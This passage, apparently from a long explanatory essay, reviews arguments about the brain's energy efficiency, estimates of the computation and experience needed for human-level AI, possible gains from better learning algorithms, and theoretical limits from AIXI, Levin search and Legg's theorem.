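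Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel was impressed by Cannell's analysis but couldn't tell whether it was correct. Two days after DaemonicSigil's post, he announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The prize was for advancing the technical debate, and the announcement ruled out any verdict on who was right. More than a hundred comments followed. In July 2023, the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* named four winners (Ege Erdil, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Byrnes), who received $150 each. Cannell paid part of the prize money.

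The winners' strongest objections were to the claim about wiring. Erdil suggested checking it against a real cable, and another entrant did so for 100 metres of commercially available coaxial cable. The cable turns about nine-tenths of the signal's power into heat, but the remaining signal could in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. That works out at about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, some 200 times less than the lower end of Cannell's range. The example shows that physics sets no general minimum of the kind Cannell described, although it doesn't show that a brain could use wires this efficient, because such a cable is far too thick to fit in a chip or a skull.

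Byrnes's *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* explains why the tiles were a mistake even for the tiny wires on a chip. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost at once. No piece of the wire holds an old bit that the next piece has to overwrite, so the Landauer limit doesn't apply. Chip wires do use 10 to 100 femtojoules per millimetre, but the coaxial-cable entry attributes this to a range of engineering constraints.

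The dispute about reliable bits ended less clearly. Cannell objected that DaemonicSigil's longer analysis, *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*, averaged the cost over many attempts, when a particular bit in a logic circuit has to be right at a particular moment. Gietelink Oldenziel, who judged the contest as a self-described layman, had once given a talk presenting Cannell's view but later became "much more skeptical". The judge thought the tile model was probably invalid but found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

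### What a synapse computes

Without the wiring minimum, Cannell's case depends mostly on how much computing a synapse does. Around 10,000 molecules carry each signal across a synapse, and thousands of ions then flood into the next cell, which has to pump them out again. All of these movements are irreversible. In the discussion below the prize announcement, Yudkowsky asked Cannell how this process could be within even three orders of magnitude of the most efficient possible way to think.

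Cannell replied that a synapse stores its own strength, multiplies by it and adjusts it as the brain learns. He estimated that an electronic circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do all this, so thousands of ions are about what one should expect. Yudkowsky still thought this failed a basic sanity check.

A third participant argued that Cannell was confusing the computation needed to simulate a synapse with the computation the synapse performs. A computer might need 10^15 operations a second to simulate the particles of a gas in a container, but nobody would say the gas is performing 10^15 operations a second. An artificial network can often lose many of its connections and behave much as before, and the same may be true of the brain. If so, some of what Cannell counts as useful multiplication contributes little to thinking. This objection seems to me the strongest, because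 it would hold even if every number in *Brain Efficiency* were correct.

 

Two published estimates put the brain's energy use at or near the physical minimum, but the result depends heavily on what one counts. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) places the cortex at the Landauer limit, with 1.2 × 10^21 operations a second. It counts each shift in position of a single proton inside an ion channel, a pore that lets ions into a neuron, as a logical operation. Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, find that the brain uses only 1.26 times the limit. They simulated spherical clusters of model neurons, worked out how much information the clusters' repeating patterns of activity could hold and process, and scaled the result up to a whole brain. They accept that the number of patterns would be infinite if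 one could distinguish firing times perfectly, so their estimate of the brain's storage depends on where they stop counting. Neither estimate establishes that thinking uses all this activity.

The physicist Jess Riedel expects the opposite. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel points out that most of what goes on in the brain, such as keeping cells alive, produces heat but has nothing to do with computation. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, says we are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes, and so can't state precisely how it balances energy against performance.

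### Measurements in cortex, flies and pigeons

Biologists can avoid some of this difficulty by measuring how much information a neuron passes on, without deciding what the information is for. According to *Brain activity and cognition*, the first explicit figures came from Simon Laughlin and colleagues, who found that blowfly eyes use about 10,000 ATP molecules per bit. Karbowski (2024), in *Information Thermodynamics*, gives a matching figure of about 10^5 kT for sending one bit through a synapse, which is roughly 150,000 times the Landauer limit. Storing one bit in a synapse by learning takes about 50 times as much energy as sending one.

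In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) estimated that neurons in the human cortex use 35 times as much energy sending signals to other neurons as they use on computation, which roughly means combining the signals they receive. The ratio depends on many estimated quantities, and it was just over 20 in the first version of their study, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020). This supports Cannell's view that moving signals around uses most of the energy, whether or not his argument about tiles is correct.

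The same is true of chips. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 20 femtojoules, but fetching them from memory can take 64,000 times as much, according to figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*. A brain avoids much of this energy use by storing each connection's strength in the synapse that uses it. Cannell estimates that a graphics processor would use about 300 kilowatts just to fetch the connection strengths of a brain-sized network from memory a hundred times a second.

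But Levy and Calvert also support Yudkowsky. They calculate that even the computation in a neuron uses about 10^8 times as much energy as the physical ideal. They also calculate that, given the energy that living cells have to use, a neuron would get the most bits per joule with about 2,000 active synapses. This is close to the number they derived from anatomical and physiological data. So a neuron may be about as energy-efficient as a neuron can be, even though it uses far more energy than the physical minimum.

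Measurements in pigeons suggest that mammalian brains haven't reached even the biological optimum for energy use. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* compared six mammals, from rodents to humans, and found that the average neuron uses nearly the same amount of glucose in each. Pigeon neurons use about a third as much, according to *Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons*. For that study, von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues (2022) injected ten pigeons, four awake and six anaesthetised, with radioactive glucose and followed it through their brains with a scanner. They used the scans and blood samples to calculate how much glucose each gram of brain used, then divided this by an earlier count of neurons per gram, as Scientific American explains.

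The average pigeon neuron used about a third as much glucose as the average mammalian one. Bird neurons are smaller, but von Eugen says the difference is too large for size alone to explain. The study was small and didn't measure how much work each neuron did, so it can't show whether birds get more thinking out of each joule. Even if they do, a factor of three is only half an order of magnitude, and Yudkowsky's argument requires nearly six orders of magnitude.

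Human evolution doesn't seem to have minimized the brain's energy use either. *The human brain's energy puzzle* (Dolan, 2023) reports a study which found that regions involved in memory and reasoning use significantly more energy than others. Presumably the benefits of the extra ability outweighed the need for more food.

### Better hardware and better methods

The size of the gap matters for how far hardware can improve. Cannell reckons that if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limit, chips could keep improving for perhaps two decades after matching it. He thinks most of that improvement isn't possible, and estimated in 2022 that graphics processors were already within one or two orders of magnitude of their own limits.

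Byrnes doubts that this matters much for AGI. He notes that even if a server needed a thousand times the brain's power to do the same work, or about 20 kilowatts, the electricity would cost less per hour than his local minimum wage. Cannell replied that energy matters a lot for robots, which have to carry their power supply, and that all the power the world generates would run only about 250 million such servers. That would seriously limit how many AGIs could run at once, but it wouldn't stop someone from building the first one.

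*Brain Efficiency* says in a footnoted line that it does not directly address whether the brain's algorithm is good, which is a separate question. Elsewhere, Cannell argues that the algorithm is probably efficient because the same evolutionary process shaped both the cells and the way they learn. Yudkowsky also reasons from neurons to software but reaches the opposite conclusion, and both inferences are equally loose. One critic replied to Cannell that people differ far more in intellectual ability than their brains differ in energy efficiency, which would be odd if the brain's software were already close to the best possible. Cannell attributed much of the difference to experience, since two copies of the same learning system will develop different abilities if they learn from different data.

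Cannell himself gave a good example of why efficient hardware is little evidence of efficient software. A student's first neural network may waste most of a graphics processor's arithmetic by multiplying by zeros or duplicating work, but the processor still performs the same number of operations per joule.

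## How much computation and experience human-level ability requires

We can't work out from the brain's energy use how many operations a computer would need to do the same thinking. Carlsmith made the most thorough attempt to estimate that number in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He estimated how much computing power would be enough to run a system that matches the brain, given the right software, rather than the minimum that could work. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to cross the river, though a better design might need far fewer.

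### Carlsmith's estimates

Carlsmith gives most weight to counting the signals that neurons send each other. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and he estimates that an average synapse receives between one signal every ten seconds and one every second, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. He cites a calculation that if neurons fired even 1.8 times a second on average, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, whereas some older estimates assumed about 100 times a second.

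The simplest model of a synapse needs one FLOP per signal, because each signal raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage, which a computer can represent with one addition. Carlsmith allows for up to 100 FLOP, because the current through a real synapse rises and fades, and because learning changes the synapse's strength. With 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second, the estimate ranges from 10^13 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s to 10^15 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s.

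The computer also has to work out when each of roughly 10^11 neurons fires. This takes 10^13 FLOP/s if it applies a very simple rule to every neuron 100 times a second, and about 10^17 FLOP/s if it solves the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a detailed model of the currents through a cell's membrane, 10,000 times a second. Carlsmith doubts that the brain's other kinds of signalling would add much, so his range for the whole brain is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

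This estimate could be too low. The Coefficient Giving report points out that it counts no computation for a synapse when no signal is arriving. A simulation that updated every synapse a thousand times a second would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. Single neurons may also compute more than the simple models assume. Carlsmith estimates that an artificial network trained to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron needs about 10^10 FLOP/s. If every neuron needed as much, the total would be 10^21 FLOP/s.

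The estimate could also be much too high, as Carlsmith shows by applying the same method to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors, and its clock ticks about 10^9 times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which is 200,000 times the roughly 10^14 it actually does. Counting synapses may overestimate the brain's computation in a similar way. In recordings, the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often varies in only about ten independent ways, which suggests that many of them do the same job. On balance, Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower number more convincing.

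Another approach is to take a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, and scale up the computation that job requires. The retina, at the back of the eye, processes images before sending them on through about a million nerve fibres. The roboticist Hans Moravec treated its job as detecting edges and movement, and each detection took his robots about 100 calculations. Doing this ten times a second for every fibre takes 10^6 × 100 × 10 = 10^9 calculations a second. The brain has at least 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and up to a million times as many synapses, so the estimate for the whole brain is between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations a second.

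More recent models of the retina give far higher numbers. Carlsmith estimates that two artificial networks that predict the signals retinal cells send would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, or 10^16 to 10^20 when scaled up to a brain. Moravec did leave out some of the retina's work, such as adjusting to bright and dim light. But these networks are also built to reproduce the retina's output signal by signal, which AGI doesn't have to do. Moravec was estimating the computation needed to do the retina's job.

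Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex starts with EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. It uses 10^9 FLOP per photograph, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten photographs a second, which is roughly how fast people can recognise images. His middle estimate assumes that this sort of task occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, and that fully matching human vision would take 100 times as much computation. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". He compares asking what share of the visual cortex the task occupies to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, because it isn't clear that the question makes sense.

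Finally, the Landauer limit, which is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, suggests an upper bound. The brain's 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one erases at least 8 bits, so a brain that worked like an ordinary computer could do at most about 10^21 such operations a second. This bound isn't strict, because the brain may work quite differently, but several physicists and computer scientists told Carlsmith that the real requirement is probably orders of magnitude lower.

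Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, can do about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. So if 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, a single chip can already do the arithmetic for human-level thought, even with a design no better than the brain's. Carlsmith assumes, however, that the computer has enough memory and can access it fast enough.

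### Whether one gaming card is enough

Byrnes's guess that a single gaming PC could run AGI starts from Carlsmith's signal count. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he argues for the lower part of the range. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15 because the higher number assumes all neurons have as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He also thinks one FLOP per signal is plenty, since one study of those cells suggests that some of what they do amounts to simple ANDs and ORs. That gives him 10^14 FLOP/s, which he considers a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released in 2022, does about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

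When Byrnes wrote, in January 2023, the median of 108 forecasts on the website Metaculus was much higher, at 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for running an AGI five years after its first demonstration. He suspects the forecasters were imagining a larger version of today's language models, whereas he expects a new kind of algorithm.

Cannell's main objection is that a graphics card does arithmetic much faster than it can fetch the numbers it needs from memory. Cannell notes that the cards of 2022 could do up to 10^15 low-precision operations a second but could fetch only about 10^12 bytes, or one byte for every thousand operations. The brain doesn't have this problem because each synapse stores its own strength. If a card had to fetch one byte for each of the 10^14 signals the brain handles in a second, it would need 100 seconds. It would also need to store 10^14 bytes, about four thousand times the 24 gigabytes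 of memory on an RTX 4090.

Data centres reduce the fetching problem by using each number they fetch for many users' requests at once, but that doesn't help someone running one mind on one graphics card. Cannell thinks training an AGI would take about 1,000 graphics processors because of memory.

Simulating a brain on a graphics card would also waste computation on silent synapses. Graphics cards are good at multiplying full grids of numbers, but they usually carry out the multiplications by zero too. Carlsmith cites a chip maker's estimate that 50% to 98% of the multiplications in artificial networks are wasted this way. At the low firing rates he and Byrnes assume for the brain, a card that updated every synapse each millisecond would waste well over 99%. Carlsmith sees this as an engineering problem that new chips could solve. He may be right, but Byrnes's claim is about a card that people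 already own.

Byrnes answers that an AGI wouldn't need to store a number for every synapse, because the brain stores far fewer bits than it has synapses. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge language models have, and that this would compress to about 10^10 bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, which someone would accumulate by permanently storing 100 bits a second for 25 years. An RTX 4090 could read all of it about 100 times a second. People don't seem to search their whole memory with every thought anyway, since a hint often helps them remember something they couldn't a moment before.

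A reader then reminded Byrnes of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that storing those books alone takes about 3 gigabytes, and in 2024 he raised his upper limit from 10 gigabytes to 100. He kept his odds for the gaming PC the same. But 100 gigabytes won't fit on a 24-gigabyte graphics card, and the PC's main memory is much slower, so his case now depends on the true figure being well below his limit.

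Cannell also suspects that compressing the brain's memory would increase the computation needed to use it. Byrnes replies that if this were why the brain has so many synapses, it should get more thinking out of each FLOP than GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He estimates that it gets about ten times less. His estimate treats one pass through GPT-3 as equivalent to a human thought lasting 0.3 seconds. I don't think this is strong evidence, since one pass produces only a word or part of a word.

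The 1995 home computer in Yudkowsky's remark would have done about 10^8 operations a second, a millionth of Byrnes's figure. Yudkowsky made the remark in a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and Byrnes could find no written argument for it. Byrnes's doubts are again mostly about memory. A 286, the even older chip that Yudkowsky thought would be enough for a superintelligence, can address at most 16 megabytes, and Byrnes suspects that this can't hold enough knowledge of the world to do what people do. The chip would also be too slow to work out the missing knowledge each time it was needed.

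### How much of the brain thinking needs

Some evidence suggests that thinking uses only a small part of the brain's machinery, which would make very low estimates easier to believe. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), calculated how much information people's actions convey in activities from typing to memory contests, and kept getting about 10 bits a second. A fast typist, for example, types about ten characters a second, and each character of English conveys only about one bit because the letters before it make it fairly easy to guess. The senses take in about 10^9 bits a second, a hundred million times as much.

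However, the length of an answer is a poor measure of the work that went into it. A chess player with 32 possible moves conveys five bits by choosing one, even after thinking for half an hour. The answer to a 3-SAT problem is yes or no, which is one bit, but finding it can take longer than anyone could wait. The low rate means that people act on very little of what they take in, but it doesn't measure how much computation they need to select what they act on.

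The psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the physicist of the Landauer limit) made a similar estimate for memory in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986). From experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures and later took a test, he found that they retained roughly two bits per second of study. Over a lifetime, allowing for forgetting, this comes to about 10^9 bits, the same number Turing had guessed for a machine that could play the imitation game. That is about 125 megabytes, which would have fitted on the hard disk of a 1995 home computer.

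Tests like these measure what people can recall or recognise, so they may miss skills such as riding a bicycle. Kim Peek's books alone would come to more than 20 times Landauer's figure. A learner may also need far more storage than the finished knowledge takes up. Engineers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. Byrnes suggests that most of the large network's capacity is used to track a huge number of unlikely hypotheses, in case evidence for one of them builds up. If the brain does the same, Landauer's figure may help estimate the memory needed to run a trained mind, but not the memory needed to train it.

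People can also think without large parts of the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, contains about 69 billion neurons, around 80% of the total. A few people are born without one, and according to some reports their intelligence is only mildly affected, if at all. Carlsmith also mentions a study of 71 patients who had surgery to remove or disconnect one hemisphere because of severe epilepsy. Researchers could compare IQ before and after surgery for 53 of them, and in 34 it changed by less than 15 points.

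Lacking a cerebellum or a hemisphere saves less computation than it might seem to. The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons but only about a tenth of its mass, and uses less than a tenth of its energy. Many people without a cerebellum have trouble with movement, some have serious cognitive problems, and researchers dispute the reports of people with no symptoms. Losing a hemisphere saves only a factor of two, and the epilepsy patients were already severely ill before surgery, so their IQs could stay stable without being normal. Carlsmith expects that some human abilities need most of the brain, and doubts that leaving parts out would reduce the computation even tenfold.

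Byrnes is more willing to leave out the cerebellum, because he thinks it exists mainly to compensate for how slowly neurons send signals. Chips don't have this delay. But he expects most of the reduction in computation to come from programming the brain's methods directly instead of simulating neurons, and we can't estimate the size of that reduction from any of the medical cases.

### The cost of a lifetime's learning

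A newborn can't do most of what an adult can, so human-level ability requires years of learning as well as the computing speed of an adult brain. A person can grow up and become an expert in something in thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would use about 10^24 FLOP in that time, which is about a twentieth of the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

The sum comes from a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, on when AI might transform the world. Byrnes discusses it in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*. Cotra estimated that 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million in 2019. In her forecast, she multiplied the figure by about 1,000 to allow for machines learning less efficiently than people, and she gave this forecasting method a weight of only 5%.

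One of Cotra's reasons for doubting that 10^24 FLOP would be enough to train transformative AI was that companies could already afford that much. DeepMind had used about 10^23 FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and if ten times as much were enough for transformative AI, some company would surely have trained it already. Byrnes replies that nobody can train an algorithm that nobody has discovered. The reply is fair, but it makes the claim that 10^24 FLOP is enough hard to test, because the missing algorithm could explain any failure of today's methods at that scale.

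Cotra also found that manufacturing human inventions tends to take three to five orders of magnitude more energy than growing their natural counterparts, and she thought training might be similar. Byrnes objects that this counts the same inefficiency twice. Carlsmith had already converted the brain's work into operations on a chip, and a computer doing 10^15 FLOP/s with the chips of the time would have used about 200 kilowatts, compared with the brain's 20 watts. Multiplying by another thousand assumes that the algorithm is worse as well as the hardware.

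Training may be the weakest point in the case for modest hardware. If a learner needs 10^14 FLOP/s to learn at human speed, training it on an RTX 4090 would take over 30 years, about as long as a person takes. Byrnes points out that clever 15-year-olds program better than most adults, so half that time might be enough. Reducing it to a few months depends on his guess that not simulating neurons would cut the computation by a factor of 100.

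Byrnes points out a striking difference between people and language models. Raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. For AI, the forecaster Holden Karnofsky estimated that training takes several hundred million times the computation of running one copy for a year. Byrnes has no firm explanation for the difference, but if AGI turns out to be more like the child, anyone with enough hardware to run one copy could train a new one in 20 years, or sooner with more hardware.

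### Children and language models

The experience that people and machines need is easiest to compare for language. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by early adolescence. Qwen3, a family of language models that Alibaba released in 2025, trained on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 27 trillion words, about 270,000 times as many as the child hears.

The models also learn much more than any child does, including dozens of languages and most of what people have written about chemistry, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, makes it fairer by limiting each model to 100 million words of training text and testing mainly its grasp of language. In the first year, the winning models did better on the organisers' tests than some models trained on trillions of words. This shows that a model can learn grammar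 and basic comprehension from much less text than usual, but not that 100 million words are enough for general intelligence.

 

Children also see, hear and touch things. Carlsmith cites an estimate that each eye sends the brain about 20 million bits a second. At that rate, a child would receive about 2 × 10^14 bytes through one eye in its first four years of waking life, slightly more than the text Qwen3 was trained on. But people who are blind from birth learn language and everything else that general intelligence requires, so this visual data can't be essential.

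Learning from little experience may also take a lot of computation. Training GPT-3 took about 10^12 FLOP per token. A person listening to three words a second uses about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per word if Carlsmith's central figure is right, though much of that computation is for things other than language. The 2024 BabyLM competition showed the same trade-off in machines. With the amount of text fixed, models that used more training compute generally did better. So people's data efficiency isn't evidence that they learn with little computation.

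Byrnes mostly rejects the common explanation that children need so little experience because evolution did part of the learning in advance. On that view, a newborn's brain resembles a model that has already trained on millions of lifetimes, and the 10^24 FLOP covers only the last stage of training. Byrnes accepts that evolution has tuned the brain's architecture and the settings of its learning rules, but thinks a small team of programmers could find adequate settings by trial and error. The genome is also far too small to list the strengths of 10^14 synapses, and calculus and programming are much too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them.

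These points are evidence against inherited knowledge, but not against an inherited talent for learning. A good set of learning rules could be short and still be extremely hard to find. If so, the designers of an AGI would have to repeat evolution's search through research and failed experiments, even if the final training run took little computation.

### How far learning could improve on the brain's

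Nobody has built a system that learns everything people can with less computation than they use, so estimates of the possible improvement are mostly guesswork. The most detailed is in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. The paper examines how far AI could improve through better software alone, and lists seven ways to improve on human learning.

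| Possible improvement | Reason | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| More experience | People die long before a brain of their size has learned all it could | 10 to 100,000 |
| More relevant experience | Even an expert spends at most about eight hours a day learning the job | 3 to 10 |
| Better teaching material | Most lessons are far from the best that anyone could write | 3 to 300 |
| Freedom from physical constraints | Signals in the brain are slow, and a synapse can respond only to what happens near it | 3 to 100 |
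| Combining the best of human variation | People differ a lot in ability, and nobody has all the helpful genes | 3 to 10 |
| A better learning algorithm | Evolution searches blindly and often misses the best solution | 3 to 30 |
| Better coordination | People have to work together through language, but AIs could share their internal states | 3 to 10 |

Multiplying the low factors gives about 7,000, or roughly 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought considered 14 extremely high and suspected that some gains appeared twice under different names, so it cut the range to 4–10. Six months earlier, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) had given a range of 4–12 in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they called a rough research note.

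The largest factor comes from Chinchilla scaling, a rule that a language model with a fixed amount of training compute does best with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A brain has about 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of experience in 30 years, counting one per second. If each synapse counts as a parameter, the brain should have 2 × 10^15 pieces of experience, which would take more than 60 million years. By the same rule, a much smaller network with more experience could do as well as the brain with far less computation. The saving is 4.5 orders of magnitude, according to a calculation for Forethought.

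That can't be literally right. Reducing 10^24 FLOP by 4.5 orders of magnitude leaves about 3 × 10^19 FLOP, and OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much to train GPT-3, which was nowhere near human level. Brains must follow a different rule from language models, and Forethought allows that they might. Byrnes adds that people's skills often level off with practice, which one would not expect if their brains had barely begun to learn.

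Of the items on the list, only the physical constraints, the variation between people and the learning algorithm concern the architecture and learning rules that a brain starts with. More experience, more relevant experience and better teaching would help a learner of the same design, and coordination is about groups. The factors for these three design items multiply to between 27 and 30,000, or about 1.4 to 4.5 orders of magnitude. Even a factor of 27 would make the brain an inefficient design, but each factor is a guess, as Forethought acknowledges.

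These numbers also don't show that AGI could be trained with little compute, because Forethought is explicitly estimating how much more ability a system could get from the same training compute, not how much less compute it would need for the same ability. Suppose a new design is 10,000 times better in this sense. With the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime, it would become as capable as a human-like learner that had used 10^28. But it might not reach human level with 10^20. Some abilities may take a minimum amount of computation to learn, whatever the method, and a method that works well on a large computer may be useless on a small one.

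Step 3 of the argument requires a saving in computation at human-level ability. Apart from the doubtful gain from more experience, the clearest example on the list is leaving out irrelevant material, since a learner that skips nine-tenths of the material does about a tenth of the computation. Forethought estimates that this saves a factor of 3 to 10, and it would save a brain just as much.

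## How short a design for general intelligence can be

According to step 3, the more efficient design is also simple enough for people to find. The usual measure of simplicity is description length in bits, but a short design can still need a lot of compute to run, as two extreme cases show.

A table of the right response to every possible situation would need very little computation to run, because the system would only look up one entry at a time. But, like the table of replies to typed conversations, it would be far too large to store. AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000), is at the other extreme. A single equation defines it, but no computer can run it.

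### What AIXI would have to compute

AIXI takes turns with its environment: it acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. AIXI tries to get the largest total reward by some fixed time. Because it starts with no information about its environment, it treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about how the environment works. At each turn it does the following.

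1. It keeps the programs that would have produced exactly the observations and rewards it has had so far, given what it did.
2. It gives each of these programs a weight of 2^-L, where L is the program's length in bits.
3. For every possible plan, it works out the total reward that each program predicts, and averages these totals using the weights.
4. It takes the first action in the plan with the highest average.

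AIXI gives more weight to simpler explanations. Suppose a light has alternated between on and off for 100 turns. If the program "alternate forever" is 20 bits and the program "alternate for 100 turns, then stay off" is 30 bits, the first gets 2^10 = 1,024 times as much weight, so AIXI would predict that the light will come on again. If it stayed off, AIXI would immediately discard the first program.

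Hutter argues in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that AIXI would learn any learnable task, and sees no reason in advance why ideal intelligence shouldn't have a simple description. But the equation that defines AIXI can't be computed exactly. It requires running infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing the next observation. Because of the halting problem, no computer can always identify these programs. A computer could keep improving its estimate of AIXI's choice, but it would have no way to determine when to stop.

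Hutter also defined a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXItl. It considers only programs of up to l bits that take at most t steps a turn, and by Hutter's measure of intelligence it is superior to every other agent within those limits. But AIXItl itself takes about t × 2^l steps a turn, because there are about 2^l programs to try. If l is 800 bits, the length of a 100-character program, that is more than t × 10^240 steps. In a fuller account, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter describes a better agent, which would take only t steps a turn and be at least as intelligent as any other agent that fast, but he warns that there may be no such agent.

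Levin search, which the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973, needs a similar amount of computing time for a simpler job. It solves problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding two numbers that multiply to give a third. It runs every program at once, gives each L-bit program a 2^-L share of the computer's time, and checks their outputs. Suppose the shortest program that could find the answer in one second, using all of the computer's time, is 30 bits long. Levin search would take about 2^30 seconds, or 34 years. If that program were 40 bits long, the search would take about 35,000 years.

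Both methods use nearly all their computation to find a good program and comparatively little to run it. A designer who already knew the 30-bit program could write it into the design, making it 30 bits longer and about a billion times faster. So AIXI's one-line definition is little evidence about how short a design could be if it had to run on a feasible amount of computation.

### Legg's theorem

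Short programs have limits no matter how much computing time they have. Shane Legg, then Hutter's student and later a co-founder of DeepMind, proved this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). His theorem is about predicting sequences of 0s and 1s, but he notes that it extends to agents, because an agent has to predict the results of its actions.

A predictor sees the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. It has learned the sequence if, from some point on, it never makes another mistake. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. Similarly, the complexity of a predictor p, written K(p), is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. Let P(n) be the set of predictors that can learn every sequence with a complexity of n bits or less. Legg proves that for every n,

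if p ∈ P(n), then K(p) > n − c,

where c is a fixed number that doesn't depend on n. In words, a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be about that complex itself.

The proof uses much the same trick as the program Contrary in Turing's argument about halting. For any predictor, we can build an endless sequence that it always gets wrong by making each symbol the opposite of what it predicts from the symbols so far. For example, suppose the predictor first predicts 0 and after that always predicts that the last symbol will repeat. The sequence is then 101010…, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong even though the pattern is obvious.

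A program can generate the opposite sequence using only a copy of the predictor and a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so the sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, the opposite sequence, which it can't learn, must have a complexity of more than n bits. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be more than n − c bits.

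Legg also describes a predictor only slightly longer than n bits that does learn all these sequences. It runs every program of up to n bits and copies one that matches the sequence so far. Most of its length stores one number, the count of those programs that produce symbols forever. The predictor needs this number to determine how many programs to wait for.

This limits practical systems less than it may seem, because the sequences that require a long predictor are also extremely slow to generate. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps, or about 10^30 steps for the 100th symbol. Practically any sequence that a real computer could keep generating meets this condition.

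However, the short predictor relies on brute force, much as AIXItl does. After seeing only 50 symbols, it runs every program of up to 50 bits for 2^51 steps each, or about 5 × 10^30 steps in total. That is five million times the 10^24 operations of a human lifetime. Legg's theorem also has a version that accounts for computing time. Every predictor, however fast, fails on some sequence that takes hardly longer to generate than the predictor's own guesses, because reversing a guess takes almost no time.

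But constructing that sequence requires a copy of the predictor, and the world isn't usually arranged to prove one particular predictor wrong. (The closest case is a game against an opponent who has a copy of the player's program.) The world is also full of repetition, and a short program can learn very complex things if it has somewhere to store them. For example, a sequence that repeats one phone book forever takes millions of bits to describe, but a short program that stores what it has seen and looks for repeats will soon predict it perfectly.

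Legg's theorem applies to people too, if step 1 is right and their thinking is computable. For any mathematician, there would be some sequence in which they predict every term wrongly, but mathematicians still have general intelligence. So the theorem gives no reason to think AGI needs a longer design than the brain's.

Legg also concludes that beyond some value of n, which he puts at around 1,000 bits, nobody can prove that any particular predictor belongs to P(n). If there were a proof, a short program could find the predictor by searching through all possible proofs. That program would be a short description of the predictor, which would contradict the theorem that such predictors have no short description. Legg infers that research on very general predictors must at some point rely mainly on experiment.

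### What fits in the genome

The human brain's initial design has to fit in the genome, which limits how long it can be. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Each letter is one of four, so it takes 2 bits, and the whole genome holds at most about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

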